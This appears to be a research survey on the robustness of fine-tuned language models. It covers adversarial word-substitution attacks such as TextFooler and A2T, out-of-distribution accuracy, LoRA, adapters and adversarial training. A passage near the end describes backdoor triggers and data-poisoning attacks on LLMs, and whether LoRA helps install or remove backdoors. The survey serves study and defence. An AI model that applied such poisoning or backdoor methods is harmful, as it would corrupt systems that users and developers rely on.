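The comparison could depend heavily on the kind of attack. Jin and colleagues took adversarial texts that had fooled one model and tested them on others. The other models still correctly classified 75% to 90% of the film reviews and 49% to 68% of the inference pairs. Because adversarial texts often fail to transfer between models, a fixed collection such as AdvGLUE can miss a difference that attacking each model directly would reveal. AdvGLUE also covers more than the word swaps of TextFooler, and averaging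 over templates may help more against some kinds of change than others. Nookala and colleagues suggest live attacks with human checks as a next step.

Nobody has tested how LM-BFF's worked examples affect robustness to attack. They might make the model more vulnerable if it relies on the example most similar to the input and an altered word changes that similarity, or they might have no effect. A test would compare LM-BFF with and without the worked examples, a one-layer classifier head, and MVP with one and four templates, all on the same model with 64 training examples per class, under both TextFooler and AdvGLUE. The live attacks would take the most compute. Raman and colleagues needed about a day on one GPU for each attack, with models of under a billion weights.

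## Few-shot models on data from other sources

TextFooler and AdvGLUE test models on deliberately altered inputs, but a deployed classifier more often encounters out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which nobody has altered. Few-shot transfer might do well on such data because a model trained on few examples has less chance to learn the quirks that every dataset has. In SNLI, for example, the word "cat" tends to appear with the label "contradiction", and a model whose training examples don't include "cat" cannot learn this association.

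Liu and colleagues tested this expectation by asking whether more sample-efficient models, meaning those that need fewer labelled examples to reach the same clean accuracy, also have higher effective robustness. Some did, depending on the task and on what made the model sample-efficient.

### Interpolating between training sizes

To compare models at equal clean accuracy, Liu and colleagues interpolate between training runs on samples of different sizes.

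Suppose a model reaches 80% clean accuracy and 66% OOD accuracy with 100 examples, and 88% and 72% with 400. A clean accuracy of 85% is five eighths of the way from 80% to 88%, so the estimated OOD accuracy is 66 + 5/8 × 6, or about 69.8%. The same calculation for a second kind of model allows the two to be compared at the same clean accuracy.

For every sample size, they tried a grid of training settings plus ten random ones and kept the model with the best accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. A developer with only 100 labels could not tune a model this carefully, so the curves probably show few-shot models at their best.

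### Prompts, model size and pre-training text

The 14 datasets cover three tasks. Three are for language inference (MNLI, SNLI and MedNLI, which contains clinical text), and three are for sentiment (SST-2, IMDb and Amazon film and TV reviews). The other eight are for question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. Liu and colleagues varied one property of the model at a time. Each change improved sample efficiency on every task where they tried it, but the effect on average OOD robustness was mixed:

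| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instead of a classifier head (BERT-base) | Higher, with little data | Higher, with little data | Not tested |
| Larger model (BERT, 2 to 24 layers) | Unchanged | Higher | Unchanged |
| More pre-training text (RoBERTa, 10 million to 1 billion tokens) | Higher | Higher | Unchanged |

The advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning shrank steadily as the training set grew, and was gone by about 1,000 examples for inference (roughly 330 per class) and about 130 for sentiment (roughly 65 per class). The K = 64 that Nookala and colleagues used on SST-2 is therefore near the point where a prompt stops helping on sentiment data from other sources, at least for BERT-base.

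Zero-shot BERT-base lay on or below the line formed by the prompt-tuned models, so it did no better on other sources than its clean accuracy would predict. This suggests that contact with a dataset's quirks is not the main cause of fragility. If it were, a model that has seen no labelled examples should be the most robust.

Some results differ from the averages. A prompt made BERT-base more sample-efficient on MNLI, but not more robust when the test data came from SNLI. When models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger models had lower effective robustness. Liu and colleagues attribute this to text length, because a larger model gets better at SST-2's single sentences without getting better at longer text. Its SST-2 accuracy rises while its IMDb accuracy stays about the same, so it has lower IMDb accuracy than a smaller model with the same SST-2 accuracy. In that case, choosing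 the larger model would not reduce accuracy on either dataset. The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test it, for instance by cutting the IMDb reviews down to a sentence.

Using a larger model also helped less when there were few training examples. Among models trained on IMDb, BERT-large was more robust than BERT-base only above about 92% clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the weaker BERT-large models, which trained on fewer than 1,000 examples, were unstable.

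### Question answering with a prompt or a new head

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) covered the combination missing from the table. They adapted over 350 models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion weights, to SQuAD (a set of questions about Wikipedia passages) and tested them on 15 other question-answering datasets. They gave some models a span-prediction head, a new output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. Other models wrote out the answer after a prompt.

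Their baseline for effective robustness is a trend line through the fully fine-tuned models. If *β*(*a*) is the OOD score that the line predicts for a model with score *a* on SQuAD, then the effective robustness of model *f* is

$$\rho(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{SQuAD}(f))$$

Few-shot models with a span-prediction head, trained on 16 to 1,024 examples, stayed close to the trend of full fine-tuning, so a small training set alone did not make them more robust. Few-shot models trained with a prompt had higher effective robustness than every other kind of model whose weights changed in training. Here too, the advantage shrank with more data. As the training set for prompt-tuned GPT models grew from 16 to 1,024 examples, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. Training only adapters or LoRA matrices made no noticeable difference.

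High effective robustness does not mean a high score. The best fully fine-tuned model scored about as well on the other 15 datasets as the best model with examples in its prompt, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Someone with thousands of labeled examples therefore has no reason to discard them for the sake of robustness.

The two studies have conflicting results for zero-shot models, which Awadalla and colleagues found to be well above the trend. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Liu and colleagues compared a small zero-shot model with prompt-tuned ones, while Awadalla and colleagues compared zero-shot models of many sizes with fully fine-tuned ones. Size seems to matter on at least one dataset, SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with Google search results. Only the large models GPT-J and OPT 175B kept the zero-shot and in-context advantage on it.

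### Whether one OOD test predicts another

Both studies report averages over several test sets, but many papers use only one. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) asked whether a good result on one OOD test set implies a good result on another. They fine-tuned models on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, using prompts and LoRA, and tested each model on seven other inference datasets. The models were OPT, from 2022, and the newer OLMo 2, with up to 32 billion weights. They removed all neutral pairs, which leaves two labels and a chance level of 50%.

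The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (clean accuracy) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

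The two models have nearly the same clean accuracy, yet OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and 20 points behind on PAWS. Anyone who had tested only on SciTail would have picked the worse model for text like that in PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues write that every test set has at least one model that generalises to it, but this is too strong for HANS, where the best score in any of their tables is 66.7%.

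To separate robustness from general ability, they calculated partial correlations. They measured each model at many points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on test set *d* from its clean accuracy. The residual at step *t* is the part that the curve does not explain:

$$e^d_t = s^d_t - f^d(s^{\text{clean}}_t)$$

If a model scores 74% on HANS at a point where the curve predicts 70%, its residual is +4 points. The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals. It is positive when the model tends to score above the curve's prediction on both sets at the same points in training.

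Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the correlations between test sets. The same pair could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not become stronger with model size. Their conclusion that one OOD test cannot stand in for the rest is sound, but the table supports it better than the correlations do. On WNLI, OPT models trained on 128 examples scored between 49.9% and 52.2%, so their residuals there are mostly noise and unlikely to correlate with those on other tests. The correlations also describe fluctuations within a model's training, not whether a finished model that beats another on one test also beats it on the next.

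OPT's OOD accuracy fluctuated mostly unpredictably during training, while OLMo 2's was fairly steady. OPT's OOD score therefore depends partly on when training stops.

The study is limited to language inference, and its checks for whether the models had seen the test sets during pre-training were mostly inconclusive.

### OOD accuracy and adversarial accuracy

Two models can look equally robust on ordinary data but differ widely on misleading data. In the table, four of the seven test sets are ordinary collections (MNLI, SciTail, RTE and WNLI), and three contain examples that people or programs wrote to mislead models (HANS, ANLI and PAWS). OPT averages 71.4% on the ordinary sets and OLMo 2 averages 72.4%. On the misleading sets, OPT averages 53.8%, close to guessing, and OLMo 2 averages 67.2%.

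A similar split appears in models trained on full datasets. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models on pairs of training and test sets collected from 177 papers. For 14 pairs, at least one model had over 90% clean accuracy and lost at most 3 points on the other source. But among models with at least 85% clean accuracy, the best score on the PAWS version of QQP was 50.9%, about 42 points below that model's clean accuracy.

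One reason is that OOD accuracy averages over texts that nobody chose for their difficulty, while adversarial accuracy depends on the text near each input that the model handles worst.

Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of the possible rewrites of a sentence, and its errors are independent. A random rewrite fools it 2% of the time, but an attacker who can try 100 rewrites has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that does. Real errors are not independent, but TextFooler's chosen replacements still reduced BERT's accuracy far more than random ones did.

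Another reason is that shortcuts can survive a change of source, because the people who wrote both datasets had similar habits. Word overlap is associated with entailment in both SNLI and MNLI, so a model that relies on it can still do well when transferred from one to the other. The model fails on HANS, where word overlap does not predict entailment.

Methods that improve either out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy or accuracy on altered text often do little for the other. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, trained BERT to answer questions from one dataset and then added training data from five more. Average OOD accuracy rose from 32.9% to 42.7%. Accuracy on questions with altered characters or words rose only from 59.5% to 61.0%, about as much as accuracy on unaltered questions (63.8% to 65.1%).

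For language inference, they used an automatic filter to discard the 90% of SNLI that simple models found easiest, and trained RoBERTa on the rest. Average accuracy on ten OOD and challenge tests rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, while accuracy on perturbed SNLI sentences fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. However, the whole gain came from the three parts of HANS, and the average over the other seven tests stayed at 68.4%. Clean accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 62.6%, so the filtered model was much worse at the original task, and it was no worse on perturbed sentences than on clean ones. The experiment shows that discarding data can hurt, but it cannot show that OOD robustness comes at the expense of adversarial robustness.

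Defenses against adversarial attacks transfer just as poorly to data from other sources. Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable gain from FreeLB, an adversarial training method, on their 15 other datasets. MVP, the multi-template method, gained about 8 points under attack but only about 2 on data from other sources.

There is little evidence for prompted LLMs. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested two defences that clean or rewrite the input on three models from 2023, and compared the changes in adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The two accuracies were unrelated for Llama 2 7B, moved in opposite directions for Llama 2 13B and rose together for Mixtral. For Llama 2 13B, one defence lowered adversarial accuracy on film reviews with altered instructions from 77.4% to 58.3%, and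 raised OOD accuracy on product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the film review benchmark strongly affected the negative relationship they found for this model.

Attacks run directly against a model can also exaggerate the gap between its clean and adversarial accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues attacked GPT-2 XL with TextFooler on MNLI, the usual attack success rate was 94.9%. It fell to 6% when they counted only attacks that preserved the correct label, as judged by GPT-4, and evaded a detector trained on TextFooler's output. The 6% figure probably underestimates the real danger, because TextFooler was not designed to evade the detector and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to.

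## Training on a related dataset first, and training only small added modules

A developer with a few hundred labelled examples for one task may have thousands for a similar one. For instance, someone who wants to detect gender bias in text might already have a large collection of texts labelled for hate speech. It seems sensible to train on the large collection first and then on the small one. In 2024, Turbal and colleagues tested how this extra stage affects robustness.

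### A first stage of 12,000 related examples

Turbal and colleagues used three datasets from MBIB, a benchmark for detecting media bias, covering hate speech, political bias and gender bias. Half the texts in each dataset are biased. They trained some models on 12,000 examples of one kind of bias and then on 600 of another, and trained control models on the 600 alone. With three target tasks, two possible first-stage datasets for each, and two attacks, there are 12 comparisons with the control for every model.

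The ten models range from BERT, with 110 million weights, to Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. All are from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not a guide to current systems. The three largest were trained with LoRA, and the other seven by updating all their weights. The table averages over the three target tasks and both attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy, 600 only | Clean accuracy, both stages | ASR, 600 only | ASR, both stages | Comparisons in which ASR rose |
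|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.4 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 53.0 | 91.7% |
| BERT-large | 71.9 | 74.1 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 75.0% |
| RoBERTa | 76.1 | 76.2 | 41.5 | 49.0 | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 78.0 | 78.7 | 40.6 | 44.7 | 66.7% |
| GPT-2 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 83.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 74.1 | 76.9 | 40.5 | 45.3 | 91.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 76.2 | 76.4 | 44.2 | 44.8 | 50.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (LoRA) | 78.0 | 78.0 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 75.0% |
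| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 75.2 | 75.2 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 58.3% |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 41.7% |

ASR rose in 88 of the 120 comparisons. On average, the first stage raised clean accuracy by only 0.7 points and ASR by 3.2 points. The clearest example is GPT-2 on gender bias, where ASR rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 76.3% to 79.1%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would see an improvement.

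Every rise counts equally toward the shares in the last column, whatever its size. For GPT-2 large, three of the 12 changes were smaller than half a percent of the original ASR. The tables give no standard deviations, so it is unclear how much of any single change comes from variation between training runs.

Turbal and colleagues write that GPT-2's ASR rose by 20.4% on hate speech, but their table gives that figure for gender bias. On hate speech, ASR rose by 1.9% in relative terms, from 46.3% to 47.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.6%. The error in the text doesn't affect the general finding. Hate speech is the only target task on which ASR rose for all ten models, although by less than 3 points on average.

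A model with a first stage has seen 21 times as many examples as its control, so the harm could come from the related data or from more training. Turbal and colleagues suggest forgetting and shortcuts as causes but did not test either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a computer vision study, offers another hypothesis. Features from pre-training may be harder to attack, and a model that fits a task more closely gains accuracy by picking up features that predict the label well but are easy to disturb. This would explain why accuracy and ASR can rise together, as they did for GPT-2 on gender bias. It explains RoBERTa's result less well, because its ASR rose by 7.6 points with almost no gain in accuracy.

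### Why the two attacks give such different rates

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T as a cheap attack that a developer could run repeatedly during training. TextFooler's word-by-word deletions can take hundreds of runs of the model on a long text. A2T instead estimates the importance of every word at once from the gradient of the loss:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

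Here *e*ᵢ is the embedding of word *x*ᵢ, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. A2T then replaces words with near-synonyms, much as TextFooler does, but checks sentence similarity with a smaller network, DistilBERT. Attacking 1,000 film reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds and TextFooler 17,268.

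A2T also succeeds less often than TextFooler. Against BERT trained on IMDb, its ASR was 42.9%, compared with 85.0% for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low rates to the strict limits they set on acceptable substitutions. Turbal and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-2 trained on 600 gender bias examples, where A2T had an ASR of 16.4% and TextFooler 63.0%. They take this as a sign that a model's internal representations are difficult to disturb. But A2T changes words, as TextFooler does, and uses the gradient only to choose which ones, so the stricter limits on substitutions are a likelier explanation.

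ASR under A2T starts low, which makes relative increases look large. When GPT-2 trained on political bias before gender bias, its ASR under A2T rose from 16.4% to 29.8%, a relative increase of 82% and the largest for any model. Its ASR under TextFooler rose by only 12%, from 63.0% to 70.8%, but the model remained far more vulnerable to that attack.

### When ASR and accuracy under attack disagree

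For a single model and attack, the two measures are linked by clean accuracy:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Accuracy under attack can therefore rise along with ASR if clean accuracy rises enough. For example, when GPT-2 medium trained on hate speech before gender bias, its clean accuracy rose from 74.3% to 80.7%. Under A2T, its ASR rose from 24.2% to 27.1%, but its accuracy under attack also rose, from 56.3% to 58.8%.

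ASR can rise even if no text has become easier to attack. Suppose a model classifies 750 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack flips 300 of them. The ASR is 40% and the accuracy under attack is 45%. After more training, the model classifies another 100 texts correctly, and the attack flips 60 of these along with the same 300 as before. The ASR is now 360 out of 850, or 42%, because the attack flips 60% of the newly correct texts but only 40% of the others. Accuracy under attack has nevertheless risen to 49%. A developer who cares about how many texts the system classifies correctly under attack should prefer the second model, despite its higher ASR.

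In the experiment, higher clean accuracy rarely made up for a higher ASR. The first stage raised average ASR in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and target task. Accuracy under attack fell in 22 of those 25, stayed the same in one, and rose by less than half a point in the other two. For GPT-2 on gender bias, clean accuracy would have had to reach about 88% to offset the increase in ASR. It reached 79.1%, and accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%.

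### Mixing adversarial samples into the training data

Turbal and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. They trained a model on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. They tested it on each dataset right after training on it, and on all three again at the end. In a second version, adversarial examples made up 10% of the training data. The table shows BERT's results from the final tests under A2T.

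| Dataset | Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Ordinary | 69.9 | 55.0 | 21.6 |
| Hate speech | With adversarial samples | 69.8 | 52.5 | 25.3 |
| Political bias | Ordinary | 62.4 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| Political bias | With adversarial samples | 68.2 | 48.9 | 28.2 |
| Gender bias | Ordinary | 70.6 | 47.3 | 33.1 |
| Gender bias | With adversarial samples | 68.6 | 50.3 | 26.4 |

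They write that adversarial samples improve robustness "especially on the first dataset", which is hate speech. In the table, hate speech is the only dataset on which the samples made BERT less robust. The claim may come from comparing the two tests of each model. From the first test to the second, accuracy under attack on hate speech rose by 4.5% (from 50.3% to 52.5%) with adversarial samples and by 1.4% (from 54.3% to 55.0%) without. But the model with adversarial samples had lower accuracy in both tests.

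The hate speech results also show that ASR can improve because a model gets worse on clean text. With ordinary training, BERT's ASR fell from 30.6% in the first test to 21.6% in the last, mainly because its clean accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.9% while its accuracy under attack hardly changed.

The appendix extends the experiment to seven models and adds TextFooler, but the results still don't support the claim. With A2T, adversarial samples lowered the final accuracy under attack on hate speech for all seven models. With TextFooler, they raised it for six, by 0.4 to 7.8 points, but political bias gained at least as much every time.

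Some of the appendix figures also look unreliable. The TextFooler results for GPT-2 large are identical to two decimal places with and without adversarial samples. With ordinary training, BERT-large's accuracy under A2T is exactly 7.34 points higher than BERT's in all six tests, but separately trained models would not differ by the same amount every time. The ASR of BERT under TextFooler on hate speech is listed as 87.1%, but its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 30.4%, which gives an ASR of about 61%. The appendix is therefore weak evidence on whether adversarial samples help in this setting.

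Yoo and Qi have firmer evidence, though from much larger training sets of 8,500 to 550,000 texts. They attacked 20% of the training data before each pass and averaged results over three runs. On IMDb, BERT's ASR fell from 42.9% to 12.7% under A2T, the attack used in training, but only from 85.0% to 66.0% under TextFooler. Clean accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5%. On Yelp reviews, the ASR under TextFooler rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

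### Adapters trained in two stages

If further training of all the weights makes a model easier to attack, one could leave the pre-trained weights alone. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, did this with BERT-base. They inserted adapters, which compress and re-expand a layer's output, and trained only those. The result is the original model's features plus a correction:

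$$h_{\text{adapted}} = h_{\text{original}} + f_{\text{adapter}}(x)$$

Training has two stages. The adapters first learn to fill in hidden words in texts from the target task, without labels, and then learn the task itself from labelled examples. The first stage is meant to make the adapters' correction compatible with the pre-trained model's features, which were also learned by filling in hidden words.

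The first stage seems to matter for clean accuracy. On RTE, full fine-tuning reached 65.7%, adapters without the first stage 61.7%, and adapters with both stages 68.6%. Across the nine GLUE tasks, adapters without the first stage did worse than full fine-tuning on eight, while two-stage adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning on all nine. Han and colleagues took the single-stage scores from a public collection of adapters, so differences in settings may have contributed. Their table also has no scores for BERT pre-trained on the task's texts before full fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the extra text rather than the adapters.

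Han and colleagues repeated training on RTE with ten random seeds, and accuracy varied much less with adapters than with full fine-tuning. They also varied the length of both training stages on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical. After 20,000 steps of training to fill in missing words, the model trained in full had started to overfit, while the model with adapters was still improving. Adapters improved stability less on MNLI, which has 393,000 examples, and this suggests that they help most when labels are scarce.

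The training conditions favoured the adapters, though. They trained for 20 passes through the data with a setup from earlier work on making fine-tuning stable, while the fully fine-tuned model trained for ten passes with a learning rate one fifth as large. Some of the adapters' extra stability may come from their training setup.

There is less evidence on attacks. Han and colleagues attacked both versions on SST-2 with PWWS, a program that swaps words for synonyms, and plotted the ASR as the word-filling stage grew longer. The model with adapters was more robust, but they give no numbers in the text and tested only one task and one attack. None of the experiments used only a few dozen examples. Consistent with the finding on related datasets, Han and colleagues also found that an extra stage of training all the weights left BERT open to attack.

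### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The results for LoRA are less favourable. In Turbal and colleagues' experiment, the three LoRA models had the highest ASRs of the ten after training on 600 examples alone (49.5% to 55.9%, against 40.5% to 49.2% for the others). The first stage helped them little on average, though it lowered the ASR of Phi-2 and Gemma on political bias by 8 to 9 points. Those two had by far the highest starting ASRs on that task, 59.1% and 67.7%, so they had the most room to improve. Because only the largest models used LoRA, the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of size.

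LoRA does not protect a model against simple typing errors. Cohen and colleagues used it to train DeBERTa-v3, a successor of BERT, on 1,000 examples of identifying how two words are related. Accuracy was 89.8% on clean pairs, 60.7% when a letter was missing and 56.8% when two letters were swapped. They cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More as finding that LoRA resists noise and attacks better than full fine-tuning. Their own comparison of the two methods reports only how much each gains from adversarial training, so it does not show which was more robust before that training.

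Other recent comparisons concern attacks on the training data. A backdoor attack adds examples that teach the model to give a chosen label whenever a trigger, such as a rare word, appears. Untargeted poisoning corrupts examples to make the model worse in general. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, predicted mathematically that LoRA would resist backdoors better than full fine-tuning but would resist untargeted poisoning less well, and their experiments supported this.

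They start from a kernel, the inner product of the model's gradients for two inputs, which measures how far a training step on one input changes the output for the other. If LoRA replaces full fine-tuning in a single layer of a very wide network, the kernel becomes

$$K_{\text{LoRA}}(x,x') = K_{\text{full}}(x,x') + h^\top (A^\top A - I)\,h'$$

where *h* and *h*′ are the vectors that the two inputs send into the layer, *A* is one of LoRA's two thin matrices and *I* is the identity matrix. With the usual small starting values, the added term reduces the kernel, so each training example, including a poisoned one, has less influence. That makes a trigger harder to learn. It also leaves the model with a simpler boundary between the classes, which corrupted examples can distort more easily.

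*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) seems to contradict the result on backdoors. On SST-2, under a standard backdoor attack called BadNet, a LLaMA model scored −5.6 with LoRA and 57.0 with full fine-tuning. The score appears to be clean accuracy minus the percentage of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, so a negative value means the backdoor still worked almost every time. For BERT, the trigger worked on 99.7% of inputs with LoRA and 7.5% with a version of LoRA that adds penalties. The two findings are compatible if the backdoor was already in the model before fine-tuning, as the title suggests. Changing a model only slightly would make a new backdoor harder to learn and an old one harder to remove.

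## Adversarial training with few labelled examples

Adapters and LoRA limit how much training can change a model, but neither reliably protects it against altered inputs. Cohen and colleagues therefore added adversarial training to these methods, on datasets as small as 77 examples, and reported accuracy gains of up to 24 points. Most earlier experiments with adversarial training used full datasets, and one that used 16 examples per class found almost no benefit. The outcome depends on the amount of data, the number of trainable weights and the kind of perturbation.

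### One gradient step on the embeddings

The simplest algorithm handles each batch of training texts in four steps:

1. Convert the words into embeddings *e* and compute the loss on the correct labels.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of that loss with respect to *e*.
3. Move every entry of *e* by the same small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss, so that *δ* = *ε* · sign(*g*).
4. Compute the loss again on *e* + *δ* and use it to update the trainable weights.

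With LoRA, the last step updates only the added low-rank matrices. Cohen and colleagues train normally for three epochs, then use this procedure for 10 to 20 more.

Suppose a text consists of one word with the embedding *e* = (0.5, −0.2). The model's score for "positive" is 2*e*₁ − 3*e*₂ = 1.6, which the logistic function converts into a probability of 0.832. If "positive" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.832 = 0.184. The gradient with respect to the embedding is (0.832 − 1) × (2, −3) = (−0.336, 0.504). With *ε* = 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1) and the embedding becomes (0.4, −0.1). The score falls to 1.1 and the probability to 0.750, and the loss rises to 0.287.

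The gradient for the two weights, computed at the perturbed point, is (0.750 − 1) × (0.4, −0.1) = (−0.100, 0.025). With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step moves the weights from (2, −3) to (2.100, −3.025). The loss falls from 0.287 to 0.277 on the perturbed embedding and from 0.184 to 0.175 on the original.

Random noise of the same size would raise the loss much less. Averaged over the four possible combinations of signs, the loss in this example is 0.193, barely above the original 0.184. The difference grows with the number of entries in the embedding. A word's embedding in BERT-base has 768, and if all entries of the gradient are about equally large, random signs typically change the loss by only about 4% (1/√768) as much as the signs of the gradient do. Cohen and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why their method should beat NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings.

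### Repeated steps and a penalty for changed predictions

In the example, the loss rises in the same direction everywhere, so one step finds the worst perturbation of a given size. In a deep network the direction changes along the way, and several small steps can find a worse point than one large step:

$$\delta_{s+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\big(\delta_s + \mu\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(e+\delta_s),\,y)\big)$$

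Here *μ* is the step size and *f*_θ is the model. The operation Π shrinks the perturbation back to the limit *ε* whenever a step exceeds it. FreeLB (2020) takes several such steps and averages the weight gradients from all of them into a single weight update. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the model.

SMART, from 2019, adds a smoothness penalty. It searches for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction most and then penalises that change:

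$$\min_\theta\; L(f_\theta(e),y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(e)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(e+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. In the example, the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.750, which gives a divergence of 0.019. The penalty compares the model's predictions with each other and does not use the label.

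Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, work out the effect of such a penalty on a model with a single weight, *y* = *θx*. For a fixed perturbation *δ*, the best weight is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2+\delta^2)}$$

Without the penalty, the *δ*² term disappears. With it, for one example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, a perturbation of 0.5 lowers the best weight from 1 to 0.8. The model then reacts less to small changes in its input, but it also fits the original example less well.

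### Perturbing the words

The alternative is to train on altered text, for example by running an attack such as A2T on the training examples, as Yoo and Qi did. Cohen and colleagues propose two other methods.

The first is for typing errors. For each text, it picks one type of edit at random, such as deleting a letter, and makes every version of the text with one such edit. It then estimates the loss of each version *z* from the gradient on the original text *x*:

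$$L(z) \approx L(x) + \langle g,\; E(z)-E(x)\rangle$$

where *E* converts a text into embeddings. The training step uses the version with the highest estimate. One gradient serves for all the candidates, so the method takes only about 5% longer per batch than the embedding step when combined with LoRA. But the estimate is accurate only for small movements, and Cohen and colleagues designed the method for edits that move the embeddings far. The chosen version may therefore not be the worst one.

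The second method is for tasks in which the model writes an answer. GPT-5.2 writes five or ten altered versions of each training example, with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of style. The training procedure computes the actual loss on each version and trains on the one with the highest loss. This is more reliable than the estimate but requires running the model being trained on every version.

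### Small datasets and few trainable weights

The gains are clearest when PEFT is used on small datasets. The table shows the clean accuracy of BERT-base with LoRA on Banking77, a dataset of customer questions in 77 categories. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Training examples (approximate) | Per class | LoRA | LoRA + embedding step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 7.0 |
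| 1,000 | 13 | 66.4 | 72.9 | 6.4 |
| 2,000 | 26 | 82.5 | 84.8 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 65 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 130 | 91.6 | 91.8 | 0.2 |

Across four datasets, five training sizes and three PEFT methods, adversarial training raised average accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. The other four were one tie and three small losses, all with half or all of the training data. The gain was also small where the model had already learned the task. With 5% of IMDB, or about 1,250 reviews, LoRA's accuracy rose only from 84.6% to 85.2%.

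The benefit depends on choosing *ε* carefully. With 1,000 Banking77 examples, accuracy was 72.9% at *ε* = 0.0001. A value ten times smaller gave 67.4%, about the same as plain LoRA (66.4%), and a value ten times larger gave 63.0%. At *ε* = 0.01, accuracy fell to 4.4%. Accuracy varied less when the overall length of the perturbation was limited instead of the size of each entry, ranging from 68.3% to 70.2% for limits between 0.01 and 1. Cohen and colleagues chose *ε* from this comparison and reported the same 72.9% in their main table, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

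Accuracy also fell to between 6% and 7% when they perturbed the first, fifth or tenth layer instead of the embeddings. They explain that changes deep in the network produce internal states that no real sentence could. In the same comparison, though, perturbing the embeddings gave only 57.6%, 15 points below their result for what looks like the same setup and 9 points below plain LoRA. The 15-point gap suggests that some setting changed between the experiments.

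### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Cohen and colleagues also compared PEFT with updating all weights, using DeBERTa-v3 and a small part of Banking77. The table shows how many points adversarial training added to each method's accuracy. They don't give the accuracies themselves.

| Method | Clean questions | Replaced words | Deleted words | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +23.6 | +18.8 | +18.7 | +17.1 |
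| BitFit | +16.0 | +11.2 | +12.8 | +11.3 |
| Adapters | +13.3 | +9.4 | +9.8 | +6.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

They suggest that the adversarial signal is more effective when training can change only a few weights, and that full fine-tuning overfits to the adversarial examples. A simpler explanation is that plain LoRA had learned little from so few examples and had more room to improve. Absolute accuracies would show which explanation is right.

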